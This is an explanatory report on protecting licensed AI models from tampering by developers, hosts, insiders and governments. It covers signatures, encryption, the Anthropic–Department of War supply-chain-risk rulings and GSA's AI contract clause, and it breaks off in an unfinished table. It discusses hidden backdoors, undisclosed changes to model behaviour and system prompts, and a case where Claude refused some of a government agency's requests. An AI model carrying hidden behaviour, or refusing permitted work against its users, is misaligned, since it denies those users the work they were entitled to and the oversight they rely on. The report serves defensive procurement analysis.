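# Protecting licensed AI models from tampering and unauthorised access when the customer does not hold the weights

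## Who holds a licensed model and who can change it

A licensed AI model is one that an organisation pays to use but does not own and usually cannot examine internally. The developer, the company that trained the model, keeps control of the file that makes it work. Sometimes a different company, the host, operates the machines the model runs on. The customer, or deploying body, uses the model and is responsible for the results. Protecting a licensed model from tampering is slightly unusual within information security because the customer must answer for a hidden change but often holds none of the things an intruder would alter.

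Suppose a benefits agency uses a licensed language model to summarise claims. The model condenses each claimant's medical letters, payslips and form into a page, and a caseworker decides largely from that page. Before launch, the agency ran the model on several hundred old claims, compared the summaries with the files and accepted it. Six months later, a summary leaves out a diagnosis. This may be an ordinary mistake of a kind that turned up in the tests, or somebody may have replaced the model or edited the instructions around it. The agency needs a way to check whether today's model is the one it tested.

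Reading the summaries will rarely show whether someone has altered the model. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same claim can yield different summaries even when nobody has changed anything. Claims work also has a normal error rate that can mask the effect of a small change. According to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026), the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which uses automation in its claims work, reported 94% accuracy counted by issue but only 83% counted by claim. Those figures describe the department's work as a whole, not any one model, but a model altered to omit one diagnosis in every two hundred would hardly stand out against them.

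### What there is to change

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND on protecting weights from theft, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues describe them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Training sets these numbers. Running the finished model is called inference. The machine turns the claim file into numbers, combines them with the weights, picks a next word and repeats this until the summary is complete. Inference reads the weights without changing them.

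That last point affects how the agency should interpret a decline in quality. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit for the US Congress of how federal agencies buy AI, warns of "model drift", a fall in reliability over time. It follows the statutory definition of AI systems as systems that learn continuously from new data, but a typical licensed language model does not learn from the claims it summarises. If its summaries get worse, either the claims have changed or someone has changed the model or the system around it.

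Those surroundings, called the configuration, include the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before every claim), filters that block certain inputs or outputs, the routing that sends a request to one of several models, the sampling settings that control how random the choice of words is, and any tools, such as a search of the agency's records. Adding one line to the system prompt, such as an instruction to keep summaries under a hundred words, could make the model omit the diagnosis without any change to its weights.

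Configuration is harder to isolate than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights, which can be isolated as a single digital artefact, with a developer's know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads. Configuration falls somewhere between the two because it is written down, but in several places and under the control of several parties.

A hash identifies a single artefact by a short string that a public formula computes from the file. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash. To make a digital signature, the developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* suggests cryptographic signatures as a way to reveal manipulation of training data, and the same method works on weights. However,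 the agency needs the file to check its hash, and a customer of a hosted service does not have the file. The host could send the agency the correct hash while a different model answers the requests.

Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key. Encryption at rest protects files on a disk, so a thief who steals the disk can't read them. Encryption in transit protects data moving over a network, such as a claim on its way to the host. Encryption in use is harder because a processor ordinarily has to work on the plain numbers. The machine therefore decrypts weights and claims into memory, where an administrator with enough privileges can read them. Protection at that stage usually relies on a secure enclave, an area of the processor designed to shut out even the machine's operator. The enclave can also issue a signed statement of the software it has loaded.

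### Four supply arrangements

How the customer gets the model mostly determines who can access the weights, the configuration and the requests. The table shows who usually has access under ordinary controls, before any enclave or special contract term restricts it.

| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | Who can change the weights | Who can change the configuration | Who can see the requests |
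|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared hosted service | Developer; host's administrators | Developer; host's administrators | Developer and host; customer for its own prompt and settings | Customer; host; developer if it runs the service or receives the logs |
| Hosted service reserved for government | Developer; host staff admitted to the reserved machines | Developer, by releasing a new version; the same host staff | Developer and host; customer for its own prompt and settings | Customer; admitted host staff; developer if the arrangement gives it access |
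| Delivered copy in the customer's network | Developer; customer's administrators, unless encryption and an enclave shut them out | Developer, through updates; anyone with enough rights in the customer's network | Customer for most of it; developer for any part it locks | Customer; developer only if the software reports back |
| Model inside an integrator's product | Developer; host; normally not the integrator | Developer; host; the integrator can also swap in another model | Integrator, developer and host; customer only where the product allows | Customer; integrator; host; developer if it receives the logs |

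The shared hosted service is the easiest to buy. The customer sends requests to machines that also serve other customers. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, a commercial service authorised under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Authorisation does not guarantee separate machines. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes a newer version of the programme, FedRAMP 20x, that aims to stop requiring government-specific offerings. It also records a complaint from people who commented on federal AI rules that the approval process revolves around a one-time package of evidence at the start. Such an approval gives the benefits agency some evidence about the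 service as it stood on the day, but much less about a model that the developer updates every few months.

The developer and the host may also be separate companies. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported in August 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had offered their models to federal agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while waiting for their own accreditation. When the host is a separate company, its administrators are also close to the weights and the requests.

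Fewer people have access to a service reserved for government than to a shared one, and new versions may arrive more slowly. Those with access keep the same powers they have on the shared service, and the customer still cannot see inside the service.

If the developer instead delivers a copy of the model, requests need never leave the agency's network, and the agency's administrators can monitor the machine it runs on. But the developer then risks theft by its own customer, so it usually encrypts the copy or restricts its use. Some developers have preferred not to hand over copies at all. OpenAI wrote in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary models beyond itself and Microsoft, and that others got access through an interface, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

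A customer that buys an integrator's product may not know that it has licensed a model. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance and found that it included a chatbot. GSA officials told GAO that they had not required one and that the vendor had added it. Supply chains can be longer. Brookings cites press reports that the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude through its contract with Palantir, a data-analysis company. Another government body can also be an intermediary. GSA's own chatbot platform offers models from several developers, and a GSA official told FedScoop that GSA would keep running the infrastructure and analytics if other agencies started using it. For the benefits agency, each extra link in the chain adds an organisation that can alter a system prompt and possibly read a claimant's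 medical letters.

### Who might interfere

Six kinds of people or organisation could alter the agency's model, or get into it without permission:

- An outside attacker who breaks into the developer, the host, the integrator or the agency. Such attackers differ enormously in means. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct routes to stolen weights and a range of attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states.
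- An employee of the developer who has legitimate access to the weights, or to the system that releases new versions, and abuses it.
- An administrator at the host, who may never have dealt with the developer's staff but can reach the memory and disks of the machines.
- The developer acting as a company. Nobody breaks in here. Managers decide to serve a cheaper version under the same name, or to change how the model treats a subject, and regard this as maintenance.
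- A government that compels the developer or the host to make a change or give access, perhaps under an order of secrecy. For a benefits agency in one country that licenses a model from another, this may well be a foreign government.
- The agency's own staff, who can edit the prompt, share a login or copy claims out of the system.

The developer has good reason to stop outside attackers and its own disloyal employees, so the agency can partly rely on that shared interest. It cannot do so when the developer itself changes the model, willingly or under compulsion. Because the developer holds the signing key, a substituted model would still carry a valid signature. Assurance then has to come from outside the developer, through a record it cannot secretly rewrite, hardware that someone else vouches for, or tests the agency runs itself. For risks from the agency's own staff, the agency holds most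 of the controls.

### Secrecy and sameness

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which means that only authorised people can read something, from integrity, which means that only authorised people have changed it. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team at the research institute IAPS, applies both terms to AI, using confidentiality to mean preventing the theft of weights, training data and algorithms, and integrity to mean keeping systems free of unauthorised changes throughout their life.

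Developers mostly want to prevent theft of the weights, because the weights embody the cost of training and anyone who copies them has the product. The benefits agency loses little if a rival company steals the weights but a great deal if someone edits them. Their interests overlap, since a developer also suffers when its model misbehaves in public, and the agency badly wants to keep its claimants' data confidential. But their different priorities explain why a supplier can describe its security at length without answering the agency's question of who can change the model.

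Encrypting a model keeps its weights confidential but does not stop someone with the key from changing them. If the developer delivers an encrypted model file to the agency, a burglar who takes the disk cannot read the weights, and a good encryption scheme will also expose clumsy changes by someone without the key. But an employee of the developer who has the key could decrypt the file before delivery, alter some weights and encrypt it again, and the agency would receive the wrong model. If the developer instead sends the file unencrypted and publishes a signed hash of the version that the agency tested, anyone in the building can copy the weights, but the agency can recompute the hash each morning to check that the file is still the one it accepted. The agency would need a further check that the machine loads that file, and a separate one for the configuration.

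### How far governments depend on models they cannot inspect

US federal agencies report their uses of AI to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in a yearly inventory. It does not show how many of these systems have weights the government cannot read, but it gives some idea of the scale. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries. Brookings puts the increase over 2024 at 69%, which is a better figure than the 105% in Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That article used an early 2024 count of 1,757, but the 2024 inventory eventually reached 2,133, according to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*.

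Even that growth is partly due to changes in reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to changed reporting rather than a change in use. The count also misses some use, because it excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and because *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) allows an agency to enter a common tool once even when many of its offices use it.

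Most entries do not say who built the system. Among the more than 1,600 that do, Brookings found contractors involved in about 63%, and in 72% of those in full use. These shares are only a rough guide to dependence on closed models, because a contractor may build on weights that anyone can download, and an agency's own programmers may build an "in-house" tool on a model whose weights they cannot access.

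Older data covers access more directly. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* examined an incomplete 2024 inventory in which agencies marked 227 systems as likely to affect rights or safety. Commercial vendors alone had built more than half of them. Agencies had no access to the source code for at least 105 of the 227, and did not say whether they had access for another 60. Source code is different from weights, however, and many of these systems were not language models. In an earlier inventory, agencies had developed about half of all AI uses in-house, according to the CIO Council's *AI in Action*.

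The spread of chatbots is probably the best current evidence that federal agencies use models whose weights they do not hold, because the best-known chatbots run on closed models. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in a speech reported by FedScoop that more than three quarters of the large agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act had deployed a product such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. Government Executive counted 102 inventory entries for Microsoft's Copilot and 25 for Claude, though the administration has since ordered agencies to stop using Claude. GAO examined 13 acquisitions in depth, too small a sample to generalise from, and found that most of the contracts were for services rather than products that the agency would hold.

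The public record is thin for the systems with the most at stake. Agencies classed 445 of the 2025 inventory entries as "high-impact", a label OMB's rules reserve for AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, an independent copy of the inventory data, shows an entry in the vendor field for only 115 of them. Agencies marked 75 of those 115 as "Vendor Purchased".

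Two of those 115 closely resemble the benefits agency example. The Social Security Administration lists "Microsoft / OpenAI" as the vendor of a Policy Assistance Tool, in pilot, and a Vocational Assessment Assistant Tool, already in use, both under benefits processing. In 2025 it also introduced a general staff chatbot, intended for summarising and other tasks. Government Executive (2025) reported from an internal document that the chatbot uses an OpenAI model with no training or tuning on the agency's data. If OpenAI changes such a general model for all its customers, the change could therefore reach the agency's staff too, unless the agency's contract holds it to a fixed version.

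## What counts as tampering

If OpenAI changed the general model behind the Social Security Administration's chatbot, the agency would be using a different model from the one it chose, even though nobody had broken in. Whether a customer counts this as tampering affects where it directs its effort. A customer that looks only for intruders will miss changes its supplier makes, but treating every change as an attack will waste time on routine updates.

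A workable definition of tampering is changing a model's weights, configuration or running code without the customer's authorisation. Applying it means asking what changed, who authorised the change, and whether anyone told the customer.

To identify what changed, the agency needs a baseline. The natural choice is the model as agreed, meaning the version and configuration the agency tested and whatever the supplier disclosed about them. A bad summary does not by itself show that the model has changed, because the agreed model will also produce some bad summaries.

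A change needs the agency's permission to count as authorised, even if the engineer who releases the new version has every permission the developer can give. The agency can permit changes one at a time or use the contract to permit a whole class of them in advance.

We ask whether anyone told the customer because a contract can permit changes in advance. If a clause letting the developer "improve the service" whenever it likes authorised every change, the developer could never tamper with its own service. It seems better to count a broad clause as authorisation only for changes that the customer is told about beforehand or, in an emergency, promptly afterwards. This is stricter than contract law, and a court might well find that an undisclosed change was within the developer's rights. But the agency answers to claimants for the summaries, and it can't rerun its tests after a change it doesn't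 know about.

### Six hard cases

Suppose an attacker steals the developer's signing key, gets into its release system and sends the agency altered weights. This is plainly tampering, because neither the developer nor the agency agreed to the change and nobody told the agency about it. The altered file would still pass the agency's signature check.

In the next case, the host quantises the model to save money, storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on fewer chips. It keeps selling the model under the old name without telling the agency. This is tampering even when it does no harm, because the agency accepted the model based on the uncompressed version's error rate. The host may say that this is the same product and that the summaries are about as good, and it could be right about the summaries. It has a better defence if the contract names only a product and no version,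 since the agency then never specified which version it was buying. Tests on the model's answers can sometimes detect the compression.

An undisclosed edit to the system prompt also counts as tampering, even though the weights stay the same, because the prompt is part of the configuration the agency accepted. If an employee of the developer made the edit without permission, as xAI said happened to its chatbot Grok in May 2025, the developer is a victim too. If the developer's managers approved the edit, only the agency has a complaint. If the agency's own administrator rewrote the prompt, the edit is tampering only if the agency had not authorised that person to make it.

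Suppose the developer learns that people are getting self-harm instructions out of its model, and it tightens a safety filter overnight. By morning the agency's summaries leave out suicide attempts that appear in claimants' psychiatric reports. The developer had a good reason, could not wait for every customer's consent, and probably had a contract that allowed it to act. If it tells the agency that morning, the change is not tampering, because caseworkers can read the affected files themselves. If it never tells the agency, the change is tampering despite the good reason, because the agency is left with omissions it cannot explain, just as it would be after a malicious edit.

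An announced update may do more damage than any of these. Suppose the developer gives sixty days' notice, offers the new version for trial and then retires the old one, and the new version misreads scanned payslips. This is not tampering, because the agency had agreed to updates, knew about this one and could have found the fault by rerunning its old claims. Its protection is the contract, especially the notice period, since notice given the evening before would leave no time for testing.

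The last case is a model that the developer trained, before sale, to refuse certain requests. If the developer discloses the refusals, they are part of what the customer agreed to buy, and nothing has changed since. A customer that dislikes them can buy another model. If the developer hides them, the model is not the one agreed, and the customer's complaint is much like one about a backdoor. In 2026, two American courts considered whether openly restricting a model can make its supplier a security risk, and they reached opposite results under different statutes.

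### How Anthropic and the Department of War fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) used Claude Gov, versions of the model that Anthropic made for national security work and supplied through partner companies. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) describes the arrangement in detail.

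Anthropic restricts the commercial Claude by training it to follow certain values, running safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the monitoring safeguard only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see, and it could not affect the model's behaviour. The department's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those prohibitions were only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of how the department used the model.

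In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and the company believed that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He warned that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

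Officials were also worried because an Anthropic executive had raised questions with a software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic put in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January. The record before Judge Lin did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Amodei told the department before it acted that Anthropic had no objection.

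On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that national security required its removal. He also found that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and that the matter was too urgent to wait, according to a summary for contractors in the National Law Review. The department's chief information officer then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work. Hegseth issued a parallel designation under an older procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252. Anthropic challenged the designation under the older statute in California and the one under the 2018 Act in Washington.

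### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, made the technical case for the designation under the older statute in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

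These claims assume Anthropic has different powers. Anthropic could disable a model during an operation only if it had access to the machine running it. The kind of drift Michael described requires someone to keep feeding data into the weights. A hidden bias requires neither, because Anthropic could have trained it into the model before delivery.

Anthropic answered through a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. He stated that a deployed Claude model is static, so it cannot degrade or change by itself, and that Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the department's prompts. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model to replace it, and the department and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it for use. Miller and Swift (2026) reported in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*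 that Anthropic added in its opening brief in the Washington case that it had no "kill switch" to use. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026), the claim covered Claude once the military had deployed it on classified networks.

The government did not rebut any of this in California. Judge Lin found nothing in the administrative record that described, even roughly, how Anthropic could reach a deployed model. By August the government had backed away from the claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. According to the legal note *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, it also conceded that the older statute's designation would still let a contractor use Claude under a general licence to write software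 for a national security system, unless the department forbade it by other means. That concession is hard to reconcile with the idea that the department seriously expected Claude to carry out sabotage.

Anthropic's account of its own access is therefore fairly strong evidence. Anthropic is an interested party, but its opponent had every reason to contradict the account and did not. The account covers only Anthropic's access, however, and the cloud providers and contractors who run the machines may still have the control over a deployed copy that comes with hosting it. It also describes only this arrangement, in which Anthropic hands over a model and does not operate it afterwards, so a benefits agency that uses a shared hosted service could not rely on it.

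With access no longer in dispute, the government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a model's behaviour "in advance" to reflect the company's moral and policy judgments, whatever the contract said. At an earlier hearing, the government's lawyer Eric Hamilton had said the worry was that Anthropic "will manipulate the software" instead of merely objecting, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Anthropic could do this without accessing a deployed copy.

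### Two statutes

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against it by two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Congress defined "supply chain risk" differently in the two statutes, so the rulings do not contradict each other on the term's meaning.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (the 2018 Act) |
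|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, No. 26-1049 |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
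| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Judge Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a company's open position on contract terms. The provision's wording and history supported her reading. A 2010 Senate report gave the danger of counterfeit or malicious code as the reason for the provision, and the department's instructions two years later referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. The government argued that Anthropic's hostile public statements, together with the questions about the overseas operation, showed that it might resort to sabotage. Lin found that the government had not explained why this conduct suggested a risk of sabotage.

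Much of what officials did also seemed inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin also faulted the procedure, because the record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures and Michael had written a risk assessment that the department's rules assign to the under secretary for intelligence. Separately, she held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.

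Her ruling is less reassuring for other customers than it was for Anthropic. She observed that many defence technology vendors could try to insert unwanted functions into an update without detection, and she found no reason to think Anthropic more likely than anyone else to do so.

### The majority's argument and the dissent

In April, the D.C. Circuit panel had already refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains vital AI during an armed conflict. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

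Katsas first argues that Section 4713 covers risks posed by "any person", so the department did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The majority could therefore say it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions, as reported in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

Most of the case depends on the next premise, that a person can "manipulate" a product without meaning any harm. The majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to the petition for rehearing as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" imply a bad motive, but in Katsas's view the other terms in the list do not require one. The test is therefore what Anthropic does to Claude's function, not why. Katsas added that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble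 intentions".

Henderson disputed this premise, arguing that when a list ends in a catch-all, courts should read the catch-all in light of the items before it. Sabotage and maliciously introducing a function are hostile or deceptive acts, so "otherwise manipulate" should cover other acts of that kind. If it covers any control over how a product works, the words about hostile conduct are redundant, because a saboteur also controls how a product works. She also objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

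According to commentary in the National Law Review, the majority's reading could mean that a software company able to cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and one able to push updates could "manipulate" its own application. On that reading, even the announced update that misreads payslips would qualify. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticised the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

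The majority's defenders reply that manipulation alone does not allow the Secretary to exclude anyone. He must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available. How much this protects an ordinary vendor depends on how closely judges examine those findings, and in this case they gave the Secretary considerable deference. Henderson's reading still seems to explain better what the items on the list have in common, but "any person" is a real difference between the statutes, and the majority was entitled to give it weight.

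Katsas next applied the concept of manipulation to Claude. Anthropic admits that it encodes restrictions into the model that stop it from doing certain tasks. If encoding them counts as manipulation, the department faced more than a risk of it, and RedState quotes Katsas as calling it a "certainty". However, the two prohibitions at the centre of the dispute were contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically on the department's systems, whereas Claude's refusals come from training. Katsas connected the two by reasoning that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training".

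As evidence of that ability, Katsas cited restrictions that had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Lin's order describes one such case from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence. On Katsas's reading, Anthropic's intent would not matter, because a restriction imposed in good faith can stop government work as effectively as a hostile one.

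He reasoned that if Anthropic had already trained some restrictions into Claude, the department could fear that it might add others, and that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". MeriTalk reported that the dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in the overseas operation also left the department unsure whether the model would perform as expected.

The last premise is that no milder measure would have been enough. Anthropic said the designation branded it a threat to the nation, which an ordinary termination would not have done. The court replied that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have been just as damaging, and that the Secretary could prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of every system that used Claude. Judge Lin, ruling under the other statute, had found no explanation of why ordinary procurement powers were inadequate.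 The majority also disagreed with her on free speech, concluding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of Anthropic's advocacy.

The core of the government's position is sound. AFPI, a policy institute that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, framed it as a matter of accountability. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer said that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". A commander whose system will not carry out an order faces the same problem whatever the supplier's reasons. Anthropic can answer that it declared its limits before the department bought anything, that the department worked under them for two years, and that Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

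The three tests support Katsas on motive. If a developer tightens a filter and never tells the customer, that is still tampering, however good the reason. But he reads "manipulate" without comparing the model to one the customer agreed to, or considering whether the supplier disclosed the restriction. Every developer shapes how its model behaves, so on his reading every model would be manipulated from the day of its release. That may be a tenable reading of a statute about which suppliers the government can exclude, but it doesn't help a benefits agency decide whether someone has interfered with its summaries.

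The ruling may not last, because Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same panel or by the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. The court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case.

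### The running copy and the next version

The dispute was confusing partly because officials switched between discussing two powers that a developer can have over a model. The developer may be able to alter a copy that is already running, and it can shape the next version.

Altering a running copy of a model requires an account on the machine, a connection to it or a key that it will accept, and an engineer can look for these and remove them. On the evidence in California, Anthropic had no such access to the department's deployed models. A developer without this access still decides what its next model will refuse, because it trains that model, and disconnecting the machine from the network does not change this.

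The interval between versions gave the department some protection. A deployed Claude stayed the same until someone installed a replacement, and testers could examine the replacement first, though they might miss behaviour that Anthropic had deliberately hidden. A benefits agency on a shared hosted service may have no such interval. The developer can finish a new version and replace the running one with it the same night, so the agency has to worry about both powers at once unless it can hold the developer to a fixed version. If the agency had a delivered copy that the developer could not reach, it could concentrate on examining each new version before installing it.

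## What contracts can require of a supplier

A contract is the usual way to hold a supplier to a fixed version of a model. It can specify which model the customer is buying, how much notice the customer must get before anyone replaces that model, and what the supplier owes if it breaks these terms. The terms don't physically prevent a change, so they work only if the supplier keeps its word or the customer finds out that it hasn't.

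GSA now has standard terms of this kind for US federal purchases. On 28 September 2026 it issued *Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems* as clause 552.239-7001 of its acquisition regulation, and the clause took effect on 19 October. It mainly protects the government's data, but it also obliges suppliers to report changes to the model.

### Which purchases the clause covers

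According to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys a system in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The benefits agency meets both conditions if it buys its summariser through GSA. The clause is automatically removed from a contract if the model is incidental to the product, or if only the contractor's back office uses it.

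That exception might leave out the chatbot that GSA found inside its building-maintenance software. Young (2024) told agencies to consider asking vendors to report any AI they proposed to use, even when the agency had not asked for AI, in *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, an earlier OMB procurement memorandum that is no longer in force. The June draft of the GSA clause exempted models embedded in common products such as word processors, but the final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

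GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its buying rules that takes effect before the usual public rulemaking and lasts until GSA rescinds it or finishes that rulemaking. The clause does not automatically apply to older contracts. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, by GSA's senior procurement executive (Koses, 2026), lets contracting officers decide whether to add it, but only "with appropriate consideration", which means giving the supplier something in return. MeriTalk reported that GSA would use mass modifications for the Federal Supply Schedule, a set of standing contracts that agencies order from. An agency with any other contract from before October 2026 may not have these rights and would need to check.

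A department that buys AI without GSA has to write its own terms under OMB's memorandum M-25-22. The memorandum directed agencies to include certain conditions in AI contracts, and GSA's clause is meant to carry it out, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

### What the supplier has to report

The contractor must give written notice 30 calendar days before a material change. The Legal 500 gives adding or replacing a language model as an example. The notice period should be long enough for the agency to run its old claims through the new version. When a developer retires (or "deprecates") a model, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of the developer's notice and make best efforts to provide access to the successor. How long the agency then has for testing depends on how early the developer gave notice.

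Other changes make the outputs worse without replacing the model. According to FedScoop, the contractor has seven calendar days to report any "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens safeguards, or degrades the performance or truthfulness of outputs. In the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the seven days began when the contractor identified the change. Under that wording, the agency could learn of the change after a week of affected claims, or after many months if the contractor was slow to notice.

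A contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of gaining actual knowledge of it. It must also report, within 72 hours of discovery, any security incident that affects the model and may compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. It must then send daily updates until it has resolved the incident, and preserve the evidence for 90 days. These duties begin only when somebody discovers the violation or incident. If an edit goes unreported and the agency notices a missing diagnosis six months later, no deadline will have started by then, and the logs that would reveal the edit may be gone.

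The contractor must also disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request or to meet a foreign government's requirements. The March draft covered any regulatory framework outside the US federal government, which could have included a Californian law. According to MeriTalk, the final duty applies "following due diligence", so the agency learns what the contractor's inquiries find. A developer under a secrecy order may be unable to tell the integrator anything. "Foreign" here means foreign to the United States, so a benefits agency in another country that copied the wording would need to make sure it also covered American orders.

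At the end of the contract, the contractor must permanently delete the government's data and anything it built specially for the government, including fine-tuned weights, search indexes, caches and backups, and document the deletion. Deletion helps protect claimants' privacy, but it can destroy evidence. If a claimant appeals two years later, the agency may want to rerun the claim on the model that summarised it. The contracting officer can order the contractor in writing to keep some of this material, and would be sensible to decide whether to keep fine-tuned weights before the contract ends.

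These duties would achieve little if they bound only the company that signed the contract, so the contractor must pass them on, or "flow them down", to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the model, but only if they handle government data. The contractor must also use best efforts to vet those subcontractors, and it stays responsible even for a model it does not control. The data condition leaves a gap, because a developer that trains the weights and hands them to a separate host may never handle government data. The duties would then not bind that developer, although it can change the model more thoroughly than anyone else in the chain.

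### How the clause changed between March and September

GSA released its draft AI clause on 6 March, shortly after the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) pointed out to contractors. GSA released a second draft on 17 June, which drew more than 75 comments over the summer.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
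|---|---|---|---|
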